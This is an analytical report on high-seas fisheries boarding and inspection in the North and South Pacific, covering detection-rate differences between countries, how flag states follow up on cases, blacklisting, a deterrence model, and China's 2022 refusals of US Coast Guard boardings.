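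Even that somewhat overstates the evidence for a real gap, since it sorts the countries into two groups after looking at their results. Each country's zero is less surprising on its own. At a 26% rate, Korea would have a 22% chance of finding nothing in its five inspections, China a 5% chance in its ten and Russia a 2% chance in its 13. But all three together would be unlikely, and luck is a poor explanation for the whole pattern.

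Inspections of a country's own vessels explain only a small part of the gap. A government might deal quietly with its own fleet's faults rather than report them to a regional body, and eight of the 28 inspections were of a country's own vessels, six of them Chinese. The other 20 inspections were of foreign vessels and produced no findings. At a 26% rate, the probability of that is about 2 in 1,000.

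Both groups mainly inspected Chinese vessels, which accounted for 32 of the 38 inspections by Canada and Japan and 15 of the 18 by Korea and Russia. They may still have chosen different vessels within the Chinese fleet. Canada supports its patrols with aircraft and satellites, which could lead its officers to the worst offenders. But if targeting were the main reason for the groups' different results, Canada should have had the highest violation rate. It reported violations in 17% of its inspections, while Japan reported them in 40%.

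Differences in thoroughness are harder to rule out. Korea and Russia were in their first season, and new inspectors may check only the licence and the logbook. An officer who measures a vessel's painted letters will find faults that an officer who doesn't measure them will miss. The NPFC doesn't publish how long each inspection took or what the officers checked, so outsiders can't compare how thorough the inspections were.

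Politics may also play a part. Eleven of Russia's 13 inspections were of Chinese vessels, and Russia may not want to embarrass China over minor violations such as the width of a call sign. Canada and Japan have less reason to hold back. The published record contains no direct evidence for this explanation, but it would be naive to rule it out.

Of these explanations, the most likely seems to be that officers differ in how closely they look and what they choose to report. The western Pacific figures support this. Canada, Australia, France and the United States are allies with experienced inspectors, yet their detection rates there range from 31% to 77%. Rivalry with China can't easily explain why American officers report so much less than Canadian ones.

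Flaws in the reporting process make the figures somewhat less reliable. Members can upload an inspection report to the NPFC's website, where they must choose an outcome, or email it on a form with no field for one. For emailed reports, the secretariat has to work out whether a comment under "Boarding Remarks" is an alleged violation or a note for the next inspector. Three members uploaded 46 reports in 2025. If each uploaded all its reports, the three must be Canada, China and Russia, because no other three members' totals add up to 46. In that case, the Chinese and Russian officers chose "no violations" themselves, so those results don't come from the secretariat misreading emails.

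### Why a falling rate need not mean better compliance

The share of North Pacific inspections with an alleged violation fell from 50% in 2019 to 15% in 2025. Some crews have probably learned to follow the rules, since repainting a call sign costs little and a company has good reason to check its other vessels after inspectors report one.

But the inspectors changed too. American officers made nearly all the inspections in 2019 and none in 2025. Leaving out the three countries that reported no violations in 2025 raises that year's rate from 15% to 26%, which removes about a third of the fall. Japan's figures come closest to a fair comparison over time, because its officers made all nine inspections in 2022. They reported violations in four of those, or 44%, compared with 40% of their inspections in 2025. The two rates are similar, but nine inspections are far too few to establish whether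 the rate changed. Japan's officers classed all four of the 2022 cases as serious, but none of their 2025 cases.

Some evidence points the other way. American officers were back in 2024, and together with Japan and Canada they made 44 inspections. At most 11 of these (25%) led to an alleged violation, half the 2019 rate. The rules had also become stricter in the meantime, which one would expect to increase violations. Canada says it has successfully pressed fisheries bodies in recent years to ban shark finning and the keeping of salmon and to restrict pollution. Five of the 21 violations in 2025 concerned these subjects.

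A modest improvement therefore seems plausible, but much smaller than the fall from 50% to 15% suggests. The NPFC doesn't attribute the fall to better compliance. It notes only that inspections have increased and violations have not risen as fast. It also says that serious violations rose in 2025, although its own table shows a fall from three to two.

The WCPFC secretariat reports that inspections in 2020 and 2025 produced fewer alleged violations on average than those in other years. In 2020, during the pandemic, inspectors shortened their visits and checked less to protect both crews from infection, and the secretariat thinks they probably missed more violations as a result. It says it is unclear whether the 2025 decline occurred because inspectors were concentrating on a few specific risks, vessels were complying better, or both.

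Inspections are becoming more targeted, which may make them more useful but is likely to reduce the number of violations they find. An officer who boards to check one suspicion, such as a hidden transfer of fish at sea, may spend the four hours on that and never measure the bird lines.

### The 2026 North Pacific patrols

Operation North Pacific Guard, a yearly patrol by the United States, Canada, Japan and South Korea, began in the early 1990s to enforce a UN ban on large drift nets. It now checks vessels under several regional bodies' rules, including those of the WCPFC and the NPFC. Its 2026 results again varied widely from ship to ship.

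The American cutter *Midgett* made eight boardings during a 25-day patrol and found three potential violations, according to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026). In about two months at sea, officers from the Canadian ship *Sir Wilfrid Laurier* made 30 inspections and reported 52 potential violations, according to the Canadian statement in ECO Magazine's *Operation North Pacific Guard Uncovers Dozens of IUU Fishing Violations*. The potential violations included shark finning, prohibited gear for catching sharks, misreported catches and discards, and several failures to protect seabirds while setting lines.

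That is 1.7 potential violations per Canadian inspection and 0.4 per American one. Nationality alone can't explain the difference, because officers from the U.S. Coast Guard and NOAA, the American agency responsible for fisheries, sailed on the Canadian ship. National Fisherman noted that NOAA's statement about that deployment gave no count of violations. Neither government says how many vessels its potential violations came from. The *Midgett*'s three could have come from one, two or three vessels, so between 13% and 38% of its boardings may have found a potential violation.

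How many violations inspectors find probably depends more on the type of fishery than on the patrol ship's flag. North Shore News reported that the *Sir Wilfrid Laurier*'s crew made 41 inspections and found 39 violations in 2025. The NPFC's records for that year list only 23 Canadian inspections, four of which led to an alleged violation. Inspectors from all NPFC members reported 21 violations, at least six of them from Japanese inspections, so at most 15 came from Canadian ones. If the two sets of figures are consistent, at least 24 of the 39 violations the crew found came from the other 18 or so inspections, presumably of tuna vessels under the WCPFC's rules.

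The pattern was similar in 2024, when Canada's six WCPFC boardings led to 11 potential violations, almost as many as the 13 from all 53 NPFC inspections. Tuna longliners hook sharks, turtles and seabirds and must follow detailed rules for each, while vessels fishing for squid or sardines have fewer such rules to follow.

The rise from about one violation per Canadian inspection in 2025 to 1.7 in 2026 therefore doesn't show that crews are behaving worse, because the 2026 patrol may have boarded more longliners. Canada's statement doesn't break the inspections down by fishery, and Canada keeps individual cases confidential while flag states investigate.

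Older announcements have the same drawback. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Canada wraps up Operation North Pacific Guard to combat global illegal fishing* (2021) reports 42 violations in that year's operation, which officers carried out largely from an American cutter. The NPFC's total for all of 2021 is 33. Both counts may be right, because the operation also covers waters under other bodies and the NPFC revises some of its numbers after investigations, but neither can be used in place of the other.

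Aircraft can check many more vessels than boarding parties can, but their crews learn much less about each one because they can't read logbooks or open freezers. Canadian-led flights from Japan found 21 potential violations in 2026, about one for every 16 vessels they checked. These concerned shark finning, the killing of dolphins, pollution and markings, all of which a crew can photograph from the air.

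### What a few hours on board can prove

Inspectors can establish a vessel's current state fairly well, including whether its tracker is sealed, what gear it carries and which fish are in the hold. For what happened earlier in the voyage, they depend on the crew's written records and on what people tell them.

The crew of the imaginary longliner *Corvina* recorded 12 tonnes of bigeye tuna in the logbook, but inspectors estimate that the hold contains about 20. If their estimate could be wrong by up to 15% in either direction, the hold contains between 17 and 23 tonnes, and the logbook is clearly false. If the crew had recorded 18 tonnes, the same estimate would not have shown the logbook to be false.

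A match between the logbook and the hold doesn't show that the crew was honest. Suppose the *Corvina* had caught 30 tonnes, secretly moved ten to a carrier a week earlier, and recorded 20. The logbook and the hold would still agree. Inspectors would need the carrier's records, tracking data showing the two vessels side by side, or a deckhand willing to talk. Fish that the crew threw overboard leave even less evidence.

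The WCPFC's voluntary guides address the part of the problem that inspectors can control. Under the guide to estimating catch, inspectors analyse the catch documents, examine the freezers and fish hold, estimate the weight of what they find and compare the results. The plan for the guides also called for calibration certificates for scales and tape measures.

DNA testing helps identify fish that nobody can recognise by eye, such as a frozen carcass without its head or fins. The WCPFC's guide sets minimum standards for when the results may be used as evidence in court or administrative proceedings. Inspectors take a tissue sample, seal it, store it properly and send it for accredited analysis. The flag state can check the result by having the retained material tested itself. A DNA match can prove that a fin came from a protected species, but not how many sharks the crew killed or whether anyone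 meant to keep them, and the WCPFC's test for a serious violation requires that intent.

Photographs and video can show an investigator in the flag state what the inspectors saw. The investigator may not open the file until months later, when the vessel has been repainted and the shark fins are gone. A clear picture can still show the number that was on the hull, or a tape measure held against a bird-scaring line.

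No guide can supply information that the rules don't require crews to record. This was a problem in July 2026, when Australia, Nauru, New Zealand and Solomon Islands made three boardings on a new patrol. Australia's *Operation Antares 2026* (2026) describes the trouble its inspectors had with the seabird rules. Each time a longliner sets its line, the crew must use at least two of three protective measures, one of which is to set the line entirely at night. Officers can check this directly if the crew is setting the line when they arrive. Otherwise they have to look at the equipment, ask the master and read the log.

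The vessels' logs gave the time each set began, but crews don't have to record when it ended. A crew that started at 2 a.m. may have finished before dawn or continued well into the morning. Crews also don't have to declare which sets relied on darkness as one of the two measures. An inspector who suspects a breach therefore has to work out the timing from other sources.

Some of the rules are also unclear. Longline crews attach weights near the hooks so that the bait sinks before birds can reach it, and one rule sets a minimum weight. The Australian team found lines that combined several small weights with LED lights. The rule doesn't define a "weight" or specify whether crews may add several together to reach the minimum. A light with an air pocket inside might be heavy enough to meet the minimum but sink more slowly than lead. Australia warned that inspectors, vessel operators and flag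 states could disagree about whether the same line complies.

This could account for some of the differences between inspecting countries. Two careful officers could weigh the same line with the same calibrated scale and disagree on whether to report a violation. The commission is updating its guide to measuring seabird gear and preparing another on crew labour standards, according to WCPFC's *22nd Regular Session of the Technical and Compliance Committee*. Better measurement would make the evidence more consistent, but members would have to change the seabird measure itself to define a weight or require crews to record when each set ends.

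## What do flag states do when a violation is reported?

Flag states eventually close most of the cases that inspectors send them, but outsiders can rarely find out what penalty followed. In the western and central Pacific, 21% of the cases referred to flag states were still open in August 2026. For alleged violations found in boardings between 2021 and 2025, flag states had no recorded reply in 39 cases and were still investigating another 59. Published cases from the North Pacific show that China and Russia fined vessel owners, but do not give the amounts. On plausible assumptions, a fine in the western Pacific would have to be about 57 times the owner's gain from a violation to offset the low chance of having to pay it.

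### From the inspection report to a case file

In the WCPFC, the inspectors' final report starts the process. According to WCPFC's *HSBI Event Completed Final*, a help page for officials, each rule that the crew allegedly broke produces its own draft file in the Compliance Case File System (CCFS), an online register. A report of a false logbook and faulty hull markings, for example, would produce two files. The inspecting state can mark either alleged violation as serious. Before March 2022, each boarding produced a single file, however many violations the inspectors reported, so case counts from before and after that date are not comparable.

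Each file records a request under Article 25(2) of the WCPFC's Convention. The request gives the flag state two months to submit a progress report. Any member can make such a request, so the register also holds allegations based on evidence from aircraft, port inspections and satellite tracking.

A case is "new" until the flag state responds and "in progress" while it investigates. WCPFC's *Overview of the CCFS* lists four possible results of a completed investigation:

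- no infraction, if the flag state finds no violation after reviewing the evidence or interpreting the rule;
- infraction without sanction, if it finds a violation but reports no further action;
- infraction with a warning, which can be verbal or written;
- infraction with a sanction, if it has imposed some form of penalty or is considering one.

The sanction category is loosely defined. It can include cases in which the flag state has not yet decided on a penalty, and it covers both token fines and the loss of a licence. "No infraction" also covers very different decisions. One flag state may conclude that the inspectors misread a scale, while another may decide that several small weights on a line add up to the minimum in the seabird rule. The second decision affects every vessel that uses the same gear.

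The WCPFC secretariat reported only two alleged violations for 2020, when the pandemic stopped most boardings. It said the flag state found no violation in a case about satellite tracking and imposed a sanction in one about sea turtles.

Most results since then appear only in charts. The WCPFC's 2026 boarding report refers readers to two tables for the outcomes of investigations, but those tables only count alleged violations. The charts group outcomes by subject and year, not by flag state. The compliance committee receives more detailed tables in a document marked secure. Outsiders therefore can't compare how often China, Taiwan and Japan punish the owners of vessels that inspectors report.

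### Cases that stay open

The 39 "new" cases look like clear breaches of the two-month deadline, though some flag states may have replied without the register showing it. The secretariat published the figure in July 2026, and a progress report on even a late December 2025 boarding would normally have been due by early March. But WCPFC (2022) acknowledged that the secretariat might not have reviewed all the updates it had received, and governments often write to each other directly.

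The secretariat doesn't give the total number of allegations for 2021 to 2025, so it is unclear what share these 98 open cases represent. The 21% figure comes from WCPFC's *Progress on CCFS Cases Older Than 24 Months* (2026) and covers referred cases of all ages and sources, not only boardings. The share is probably higher among recent cases, which flag states have had less time to investigate.

Flag states do much worse with cases that come from observers on fishing vessels, about 67% of which were still open. The main reason seems to be that flag states receive less evidence in these cases, and receive it later. An inspecting state sends its report and photographs to the flag state, usually within days. An observer's data passes through other organisations first, and it often takes a year or two before the flag state hears of the allegation. Even then, it may not receive the observer's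 full report. For most years, flag states had received it in fewer than 20% of their open observer cases.

Since 2024, a flag state has been able to close a case as "investigation not completed" if it gives a reason. By August 2026, flag states had used this label 1,393 times, up from 812 a year earlier. In 510 of these cases, the national time limit for legal action had expired. In 426, the vessel or its owner no longer existed, and in 404, the master or crew had changed. All but one of the 1,393 cases came from observers, which is good evidence that prompt, first-hand inspection reports help flag states finish their investigations.

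Time limits vary widely between countries. WCPFC's *Matters Related to the Issue of CCFS Cases Older Than 24 Months* (2025) summarises the laws of 11 members:

| Flag state | Time limit for acting on fisheries violations |
|---|---|
| Philippines | One year for minor offences, longer for those punishable by prison |
| New Zealand | Generally one or two years, depending on the fine |
| Spain | One to three years, depending on seriousness |
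| Japan | Three years for lesser crimes, including falsifying a logbook |
| Taiwan | Three years for administrative penalties, ten for crimes |
| South Korea | Five years for most offences |
| United States | Five years |
| Papua New Guinea | None |

The other three are Australia, Canada and the Marshall Islands. No other member had supplied this information by August 2026, including China, whose vessels are among those inspected most often. If an investigation into a false logbook takes four years, Japan may no longer be able to prosecute, while South Korea still could.

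An owner can also frustrate an investigation by reflagging the vessel. The United States' *Proposed Improvements to the Compliance Case File System (CCFS)* (2025) calls this one of the most common loopholes. The original flag state may find that the company it was investigating has dissolved, and the register has no structured way to alert the new flag state. The United States proposed giving the new flag state access to the file and adding automatic reminders, including one for a progress update at least once a year. The reminders would be recommendations, so a government could still let a case stall, but the other states involved would notice more easily.

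### Who may see a case

Only the inspecting state, the flag state and the secretariat can normally open a boarding case. A coastal state or the organisation that supplied an observer may also see it if the case concerns them. Other members can see a list of vessels that inspectors have boarded. They may also learn the result from the flag state's annual report, because WCPFC asks members, in its *Annual Reporting Requirements (para 40 and 41 of CMM 2006-08)*, to include the outcomes of investigations into their vessels. The public can see neither the list nor the case files.

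The commission also reviews its members' compliance in closed meetings. Saving Seafood's *Critics push for more transparency at RFMOs that govern high seas fishing* (2024), which summarises a Mongabay article, describes three days of meetings without outside observers. The commission gave technical reasons for the closure, but critics suspected that it shielded countries whose vessels behave badly. According to WCPFC's *2025 Final Compliance Monitoring Report* (2026), the committee again met in closed session in 2025, although some members supported opening future reviews.

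A flag state has fair reasons to keep an unfinished investigation confidential, since publicity could harm an innocent owner or prompt a guilty one to destroy records. These reasons are much weaker once the case is closed. Secrecy then mainly hides the size of the penalty, the flag state's grounds for finding no violation, and whether the same company keeps appearing in new cases.

The commission's closed review has also covered little of this subject. The commission did not assess any of its boarding rules for 2016 to 2023, and for 2024 it assessed only the rule that vessels must accept boardings. Its 2026 review was due to cover how flag states respond to notices of serious violations and whether they report what they did. Before that, the public evidence was mostly members' own answers to a questionnaire. Sixteen members said they had met the duty to respond in 2020, but some of them had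 received no notices that year.

ISSF, a foundation that works with tuna companies, reported that the commission had agreed to review the data rules behind its compliance scheme in 2026. NAFO is already more open because its yearly compliance reviews give updates on infringements from earlier years and show which ones flag states have not yet resolved.

### What happened to five vessels in the North Pacific

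The NPFC's record of follow-up in 2025 is incomplete because no flag state used the upload feature on its website to respond to inspection reports. According to the NPFC secretariat, flag states sent all their responses by email, and in at least one case they did not copy the secretariat on a reply about serious violations. Only one boarding in 2025 led to a finding of serious violations, so the missing reply was probably about that boarding. Inspecting states also submitted eight reports late, some as much as 16 days after the inspection.

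More details become public when a government nominates a vessel for the blacklist, officially a list of vessels presumed to have fished illegally. If the commission lists a vessel, members must remove it from the register of authorised vessels, keep it out of their ports except in an emergency, and refuse to charter it or trade in its fish. Other countries must not give it their flag unless it no longer has links to illegal fishing.

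NPFC's *9th Meeting of the Technical and Compliance Committee Final Report* (2026) describes five nominations, two by Japan and three by Canada. Some were based on boardings and others on what officers saw from a ship or aircraft.

The two simplest cases ended without a listing. In one, Japanese officers saw a Chinese crew throw plastic bags and what looked like incinerator ash into the sea. China sanctioned the owner and fined the captain, which satisfied Japan. In the other, Canadian aircraft photographed a Russian vessel with missing and undersized markings. Russia sanctioned the owner, had the markings corrected and told its permit offices to check vessels before they left for the area.

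In the second Chinese case, Japanese inspectors found about 450 bags of mixed mackerel and sardine that the crew had recorded as sardine. The captain said he did this even when a bag was 90% mackerel. China replied that its paper logbook had no column for mixed catches, so officials had told crews to write "sardine" and note the proportion of mackerel under remarks. It fined the owner for inconsistencies between the logbook and the transfer records, but denied that the crew had misreported the catch.

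When the inspectors asked for the vessel's total mackerel catch, the figure they received left out the mixed bags. The defence that the crew was following an instruction may clear the captain, but it suggests a wider problem. If other crews follow the same instruction, mackerel could be missing from many catch totals, and fining one owner won't correct them. The committee put the vessel on the provisional list, which goes to the full commission for a decision.

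The most contested case began in June 2025, when Canadian officers boarded a Russian vessel and reported finding salmon, unrecorded sharks and a satellite tracker that was not tamperproof. The crew had also turned much of the catch into oil and fish meal, so the officers could not tell which species it contained. Russia did not answer Canada's first report and responded only after the vessel appeared on the draft blacklist.

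Russia then reported that some of the salmon came from a shop in port, but that a crew member had illegally kept others caught in Russian waters. Russia fined the owner the maximum its law allows for this violation, and required the owner and crew to raise young salmon for release into the wild. It found no sign of tampering with the tracker. It also said the crew had recorded the catch in paper logbooks, which the master had failed to show the inspectors because he had little experience of boardings.

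Three members thought Russia had taken effective action, and three disagreed. The blacklist rules did not specify what to do in a deadlock. The committee followed past practice and put the vessel on the provisional list, then asked the commission for guidance.

Canada's last nomination raised the problem of timing. An aircraft photographed many sharks on a Russian vessel in 2024, but Canada could not confirm that the crew had left them unrecorded until it saw Russia's annual report the next year. Russia argued that the rules no longer allowed a nomination for something that happened in 2024. Canada proposed allowing nominations for older violations, but several members thought its five-year limit was too long. Russia had also told Canada earlier that the crew caught the sharks outside the NPFC's area and towed them in, but Canada replied that the vessel's track and speed did not fit that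 account.

The NPFC's 2026 compliance report assesses governments rather than vessels. It contains two findings of non-compliance, one on reporting all species in transfers at sea and one on recording catches and discards. A third finding is that inspection reports were submitted late. It contains no adverse finding on the duty to tell the commission each year what action flag states took over alleged violations.

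Several members were marked "compliant" on subjects where inspectors had reported violations in 2025, including vessel markings, plastic, shark fins and salmon. The committee probably accepted how the flag state had dealt with the vessel. This is a reasonable way to judge a government, but it makes good marks weak evidence that crews followed the rules.

### How much must a flag state do?

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea drew the same distinction between a government and its vessels in an advisory opinion of April 2015. Seven West African countries had asked, through their joint fisheries commission, what flag states owed them when foreign vessels fished illegally in their waters. Advisory opinions are not binding, but they are very influential in later disputes.

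The tribunal held that a flag state has a duty of "due diligence". It must take all necessary measures to prevent illegal fishing by its vessels, but it does not have to guarantee that every crew will obey. It needs suitable laws, a way to monitor its fleet, and penalties heavy enough to deter violations and make them unprofitable. When another country reports a violation, the flag state must investigate, take any action needed to remedy the situation, and tell that country what it did.

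A flag state is therefore responsible for its own failures, but not automatically for those of its vessels. The tribunal added that the frequency of illegal fishing does not determine whether a flag state has breached its duty. The number of offenders does not show whether a government did what it reasonably could.

The opinion concerned fishing in coastal states' exclusive economic zones, not on the high seas. Its reasoning should largely apply there too, because the tribunal relied partly on general duties that flag states have everywhere. Parties to the Fish Stocks Agreement have also accepted similar duties under Article 19.

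By this standard, Russia's penalties for the salmon were probably adequate, but it should have answered Canada's first report. China dealt properly with the crew that dumped plastic. Its handling of the mixed catches is more doubtful, because due diligence includes having a logbook that shows how much mackerel crews catch.

### The blacklist as a fallback

If a flag state fails in this duty, the inspecting state can start dispute proceedings, but these would be slow and expensive for one fishing vessel. Nominating the vessel for the blacklist is much easier, and the threat of nomination can work before the commission decides, as in Russia's response to Canada.

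A flag state may be able to block the listing of its own vessel, because regional bodies normally decide by consensus. The Pacific bodies' conventions allow votes when consensus fails, but members rarely vote. In the Russian case, the deadlock counted against the vessel because the committee was only preparing a provisional list. But a deadlock may protect a vessel when the full commission has to adopt the final list.

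An owner can also limit the effect of a blacklisting by having several vessels. In 2026 the United States proposed letting NPFC members revoke the fishing privileges of other vessels with the same true owners as a blacklisted one. Several members objected that such owners are hard to identify and that the other vessels might have done nothing wrong. The United States withdrew the proposal. The NPFC also had no procedure for adopting other regional bodies' blacklists, so a vessel on one of those lists was not automatically added to the NPFC's.

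### Are the penalties large enough to deter?

A simple model compares what an owner gains from a violation with the penalty the owner can expect:

expected penalty = chance of boarding × chance of detection × chance of sanction × fine

Suppose a vessel has a 7% chance of being boarded in a year, about the Taiwanese rate in the western Pacific. If inspectors detect the violation half the time and the flag state imposes a fine in half the cases they report, the chance of a fine is 0.07 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1.75%. The expected fine outweighs the gain from the violation only if the fine is more than 1/0.0175, or about 57, times that gain.

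If the *Corvina*'s eight unrecorded tonnes of bigeye were worth $50,000, the fine would have to exceed about $2.9 million for its expected cost to outweigh that gain. A $50,000 fine would have an expected cost of $875.

The boarding rate is an actual figure, but the two 50% figures are assumptions because no regional body publishes the data needed to estimate them. Holding those two figures constant shows how much inspection frequency matters.

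| Area | Inspections per vessel in a year | Chance of a fine | Fine needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Pacific (Taiwanese vessels) | 7% chance of one | 1.75% | 57 |
| North Pacific | 17% chance of one | 4.25% | 24 |
| Northwest Atlantic | About three | 58% | 1.7 |

The last row assumes that the violation continues all year, that each inspection independently has a 25% chance of leading to a fine, and that the owner pays only once. The chance of avoiding a fine in all three inspections is then 0.75³, or 42%. Under these assumptions, an ordinary fine could deter the owner of a NAFO trawler, but it would take a ruinous one to deter the owner of a western Pacific longliner.

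The fine needed to deter a violation also depends on the type of violation. Inspectors will almost always notice a badly painted call sign, so with the same 7% and 50%, the chance of a fine is 3.5%. If repainting costs $500, a fine of about $14,000 is enough. A secret transfer of fish at sea is far harder to prove. If inspectors would detect it in only one boarding in ten, the fine must be about 286 times the gain. Boardings are therefore likely to be much better at deterring visible faults that are cheap to fix than profitable violations that are easy to hide.

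The model leaves out other costs. A flag state can suspend a licence, and a vessel that misses a season may lose far more than it would pay in fines. Blacklisting can make a vessel almost worthless for legal fishing. But an owner who cheats on every trip collects the gain many times and may pay only one fine. The model also assumes that owners only weigh gains against costs, although many follow rules because they think them fair or because their competitors follow them.

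Evidence from fisheries suggests that weak penalties matter. In *Rational Noncompliance and the Liquidation of Northeast Groundfish Resources* (2010), King and Sutinen combined surveys with enforcement records from the groundfish fishery off New England. They estimated that crews took 12–24% of the catch illegally, and that the economic gain from breaking the rules was nearly five times the expected cost. The fishery lay in national waters, where one government controlled the patrols, the courts and the fines, whereas high-seas inspectors control only the patrols. The estimate of illegal catch relied on people's opinions, and a study of this design can't establish how much another patrol would increase compliance.

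A randomised experiment in Chile gives stronger evidence about inspections, although it took place in fish markets rather than at sea. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak varied how often and how predictably inspectors visited vendors during a seasonal ban on hake, and sent undercover shoppers to check whether they still sold it. Predictable or very frequent inspections worked less well because vendors learned to get around them. A campaign asking consumers not to buy hake was almost as cost-effective as the inspections.

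No comparable experiment seems to exist for high-seas boardings. One would be hard to run with inspection data alone, because patrols choose their targets and learn nothing about the vessels they don't board. Researchers would need to vary patrols at random and measure violations some other way, for example with cameras on all the vessels. The Chilean result still suggests that patrols could improve at little cost by varying their dates and routes within the fishing season, so that crews can't learn when it is safe to cheat.

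## What happens when a vessel or its government resists?

When a master refuses a boarding, the inspectors can do little on the spot except report it, and the flag state then has to act. Masters in the North Pacific refused 13 boardings between 2018 and 2025, roughly one for every 18 inspections. The best-documented refusals were in August 2022, when two Chinese squid vessels and a Panamanian carrier fled from a US Coast Guard cutter in the South Pacific. China later told SPRFMO that its government had ordered the squid vessels to refuse, and SPRFMO did not penalise them. Refusal still seems to be the exception, since Chinese vessels have accepted dozens of foreign boardings in the North Pacific.

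### The patrol of the *James*

In August 2022, the U.S. Coast Guard cutter *James* patrolled for ten days among a few hundred Chinese squid vessels on the high seas near Ecuador's Galápagos Islands. *The real squid game* (2022), an Associated Press reconstruction published by Fortune, describes the patrol as the Coast Guard's first mission against illegal fishing in the eastern Pacific. The article relies on the Coast Guard and six other American officials who spoke anonymously. China disputed the patrol's conduct but gave no detailed account, so the description of events at sea comes from the American side.

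American officers boarded two vessels and reported possible violations to SPRFMO. Three other vessels sped away, and one turned 90 degrees towards the cutter, which had to manoeuvre to avoid a collision. Lieutenant Hunter Stowes, the senior law enforcement officer aboard, said the vessels mostly wanted to avoid the cutter and that it was safe throughout.

Goodno (2026) wrote in *Combating IUU Fishing in the South American Pacific* that a Chinese-flagged vessel was trying to ram the *James*. The Associated Press account doesn't establish this, because it doesn't give the flag of the vessel that turned, and one of the three vessels was Panamanian. It also doesn't give the master's intention.

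SPRFMO (2023) identified the vessels in its yearly compliance report. The Chinese vessels *Zhou Yu 929* and *Pu Yuan 755* refused boarding on 4 August. The *Yong Hang 3*, a Panamanian-flagged refrigerated ship that carried other vessels' catch to China, refused on 6 August. Fortune reported that it fled even though Panama's maritime authorities had directly ordered it to cooperate.

The Coast Guard said little about this in public. More than a month later, it published a short statement celebrating the mission, with photographs of the two vessels its officers had boarded, but did not mention the three that avoided boarding.

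### China's reasons for refusing

China sent Washington a written protest within days. The patrol also came up when China's foreign ministry summoned the American ambassador, Nicholas Burns, over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

The ministry told the Associated Press that the United States was inspecting vessels without authorisation and ignoring COVID precautions, which could endanger seafarers' lives. It called American behaviour "unsafe, opaque and unprofessional". The Coast Guard replied that everyone in the boarding team was vaccinated and wore a mask, gloves and long sleeves. More than a year earlier, the United States had told fisheries officials that it planned to board vessels in the area, and had filed pictures of the inspectors' badges and the flag the cutter would fly. The State Department sent China a stern note about its international obligations.

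China gave SPRFMO a fuller legal defence. It pointed out that it had never joined the Fish Stocks Agreement and cited a statement it had circulated in August 2015, when SPRFMO's first boarding measure took effect. Under that statement, Chinese vessels could turn away any patrol ship that was not on a register, and inspecting states had to give China 24 hours' notice so that it could verify the inspection and tell the vessel to cooperate. China also recommended that inspectors bring a questionnaire in Chinese or speak the language. It said the government had ordered the vessels to refuse in 2022 because it found no American patrol ship registered on SPRFMO's website, received no advance notice and worried about infection.

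Most of China's defence is weak. By joining SPRFMO, China had accepted that Articles 21 and 22 of the Agreement would apply until the body wrote its own procedures. Those articles require the inspecting state to notify the flag state when it boards, not a day earlier, and a member cannot impose extra conditions on the others by circulating a statement. Both governments may have been telling the truth about registration, because the United States could have filed its papers without SPRFMO listing the cutter online. The pandemic was China's best argument, since Article 22 lets a flag state delay an inspection for accepted safety reasons. But China also objected to the Americans' authority to board at all, and better pandemic precautions would not have resolved that objection.

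China's admission matters more than its legal arguments because the Agreement relies on the flag state to make a master submit. This cannot work when the flag state itself ordered the master to refuse. The inspecting state can then only protest, start dispute proceedings or ask the regional body to blacklist the vessel.

### What happened to the three vessels

The carrier *Yong Hang 3* kept working in SPRFMO's area until 25 August and left on 30 August. On 1 September, 26 days after the refusal, Panama told SPRFMO it was suspending the ship's authorisation. Panama restored the authorisation on 29 October, and the ship came off SPRFMO's list of authorised vessels in December. At the end of that month, Panama reported that it had also sanctioned the vessel.

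SPRFMO's members considered this appropriate and rated Panama compliant. The rating was generous, because the rules call for an immediate order to submit, then suspension and a return to port, and Panama did not suspend the ship until two days after it had left the area. The suspension lasted 58 days, which a master with a hold full of illegal shark fins might well prefer to an inspection.

The two Chinese squid vessels kept operating after they refused, and both were still in SPRFMO's area at the end of September. The compliance committee referred China's case to the full commission, which recorded only that it "did not assess this case".

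The United States also tried to blacklist both vessels at SPRFMO's meeting in Manta, Ecuador, in February 2023. China was able to block the listing because SPRFMO normally decides by consensus, according to a summary posted by SPREP, the Pacific islands' environmental organisation. SPRFMO reported that its final blacklist for 2023 contained no vessels.

SPRFMO's *10th Annual Meeting of the Commission Meeting Report* (2022) records that the blacklist was also empty in January 2022, seven months before the patrol. Some members said then that the list was meant to make flag states act, not to collect names. China could also argue that blacklisting would have punished two owners because their masters obeyed the government. But if that argument succeeds, any flag state can protect a vessel from inspection by ordering it to refuse.

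The other members may have been able to overrule China's objection by voting. When members could not agree on jack mackerel catches at the January 2022 meeting, they held a vote, and the measure passed 13 to one over Peru's opposition. They seem not to have voted on the Chinese vessels. By March 2026, SPRFMO's blacklist contained one vessel, the *Xing Fa* (SPRFMO 2026). It flew the flag of São Tomé and Príncipe, which is not a member and so could not block the listing.

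There seems to be no public record of what came of the possible violations on the two vessels that the Americans did board.

### Armed inspectors and the 2023 rules

In 2021, during the long talks on SPRFMO's boarding procedures, China opposed a proposal partly because it would have let patrols carry firearms, which China said would put fishermen at risk.

A boarding can endanger both the crew and the inspectors. Officers from an armed service board a civilian vessel far from land, often without sharing a language with the crew, and a misunderstanding could be fatal. The inspectors can't know beforehand whether the crew will be hostile, and they may be hours from help.

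Members settled the dispute at the same meeting in Manta where the attempt to blacklist the Chinese vessels failed. The new procedures let inspectors use compulsory measures only to stop a threat of violence, which is close to what China had wanted since 1996. They also met one of China's conditions from 2015. Under SPRFMO's *CMM 11 2023 Boarding and Inspection* (2023), inspectors must come from an authority on the commission's register, so a government can check who is entitled to board. The United States got the detailed procedures it had sought. FiskerForum reported that Alexa Cole, the American commissioner, called them "a big step forward".

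### The first patrol under the new rules

The Coast Guard went back in October 2023, days after the rules took effect. It sent two smaller cutters, the *Alder* and the *Terrell Horne*, to the high seas off Peru, where more than 400 fishing vessels and carriers were working. A Coast Guard aircraft flew over the fleet every day with observers from Peru's navy and air force. The boarding teams inspected squid vessels and a carrier about 150 metres long. The *Terrell Horne* also interrupted its patrol to find an injured fisherman and take him ashore.

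The U.S. Coast Guard's announcement of the patrol, *Coast Guard Cutter crews conduct first high-seas boardings* (2023), mentions no refusals. But it also omits the number of boardings, the vessels' flags and any findings, and the Coast Guard's earlier statement about the *James* left out the vessels that fled.

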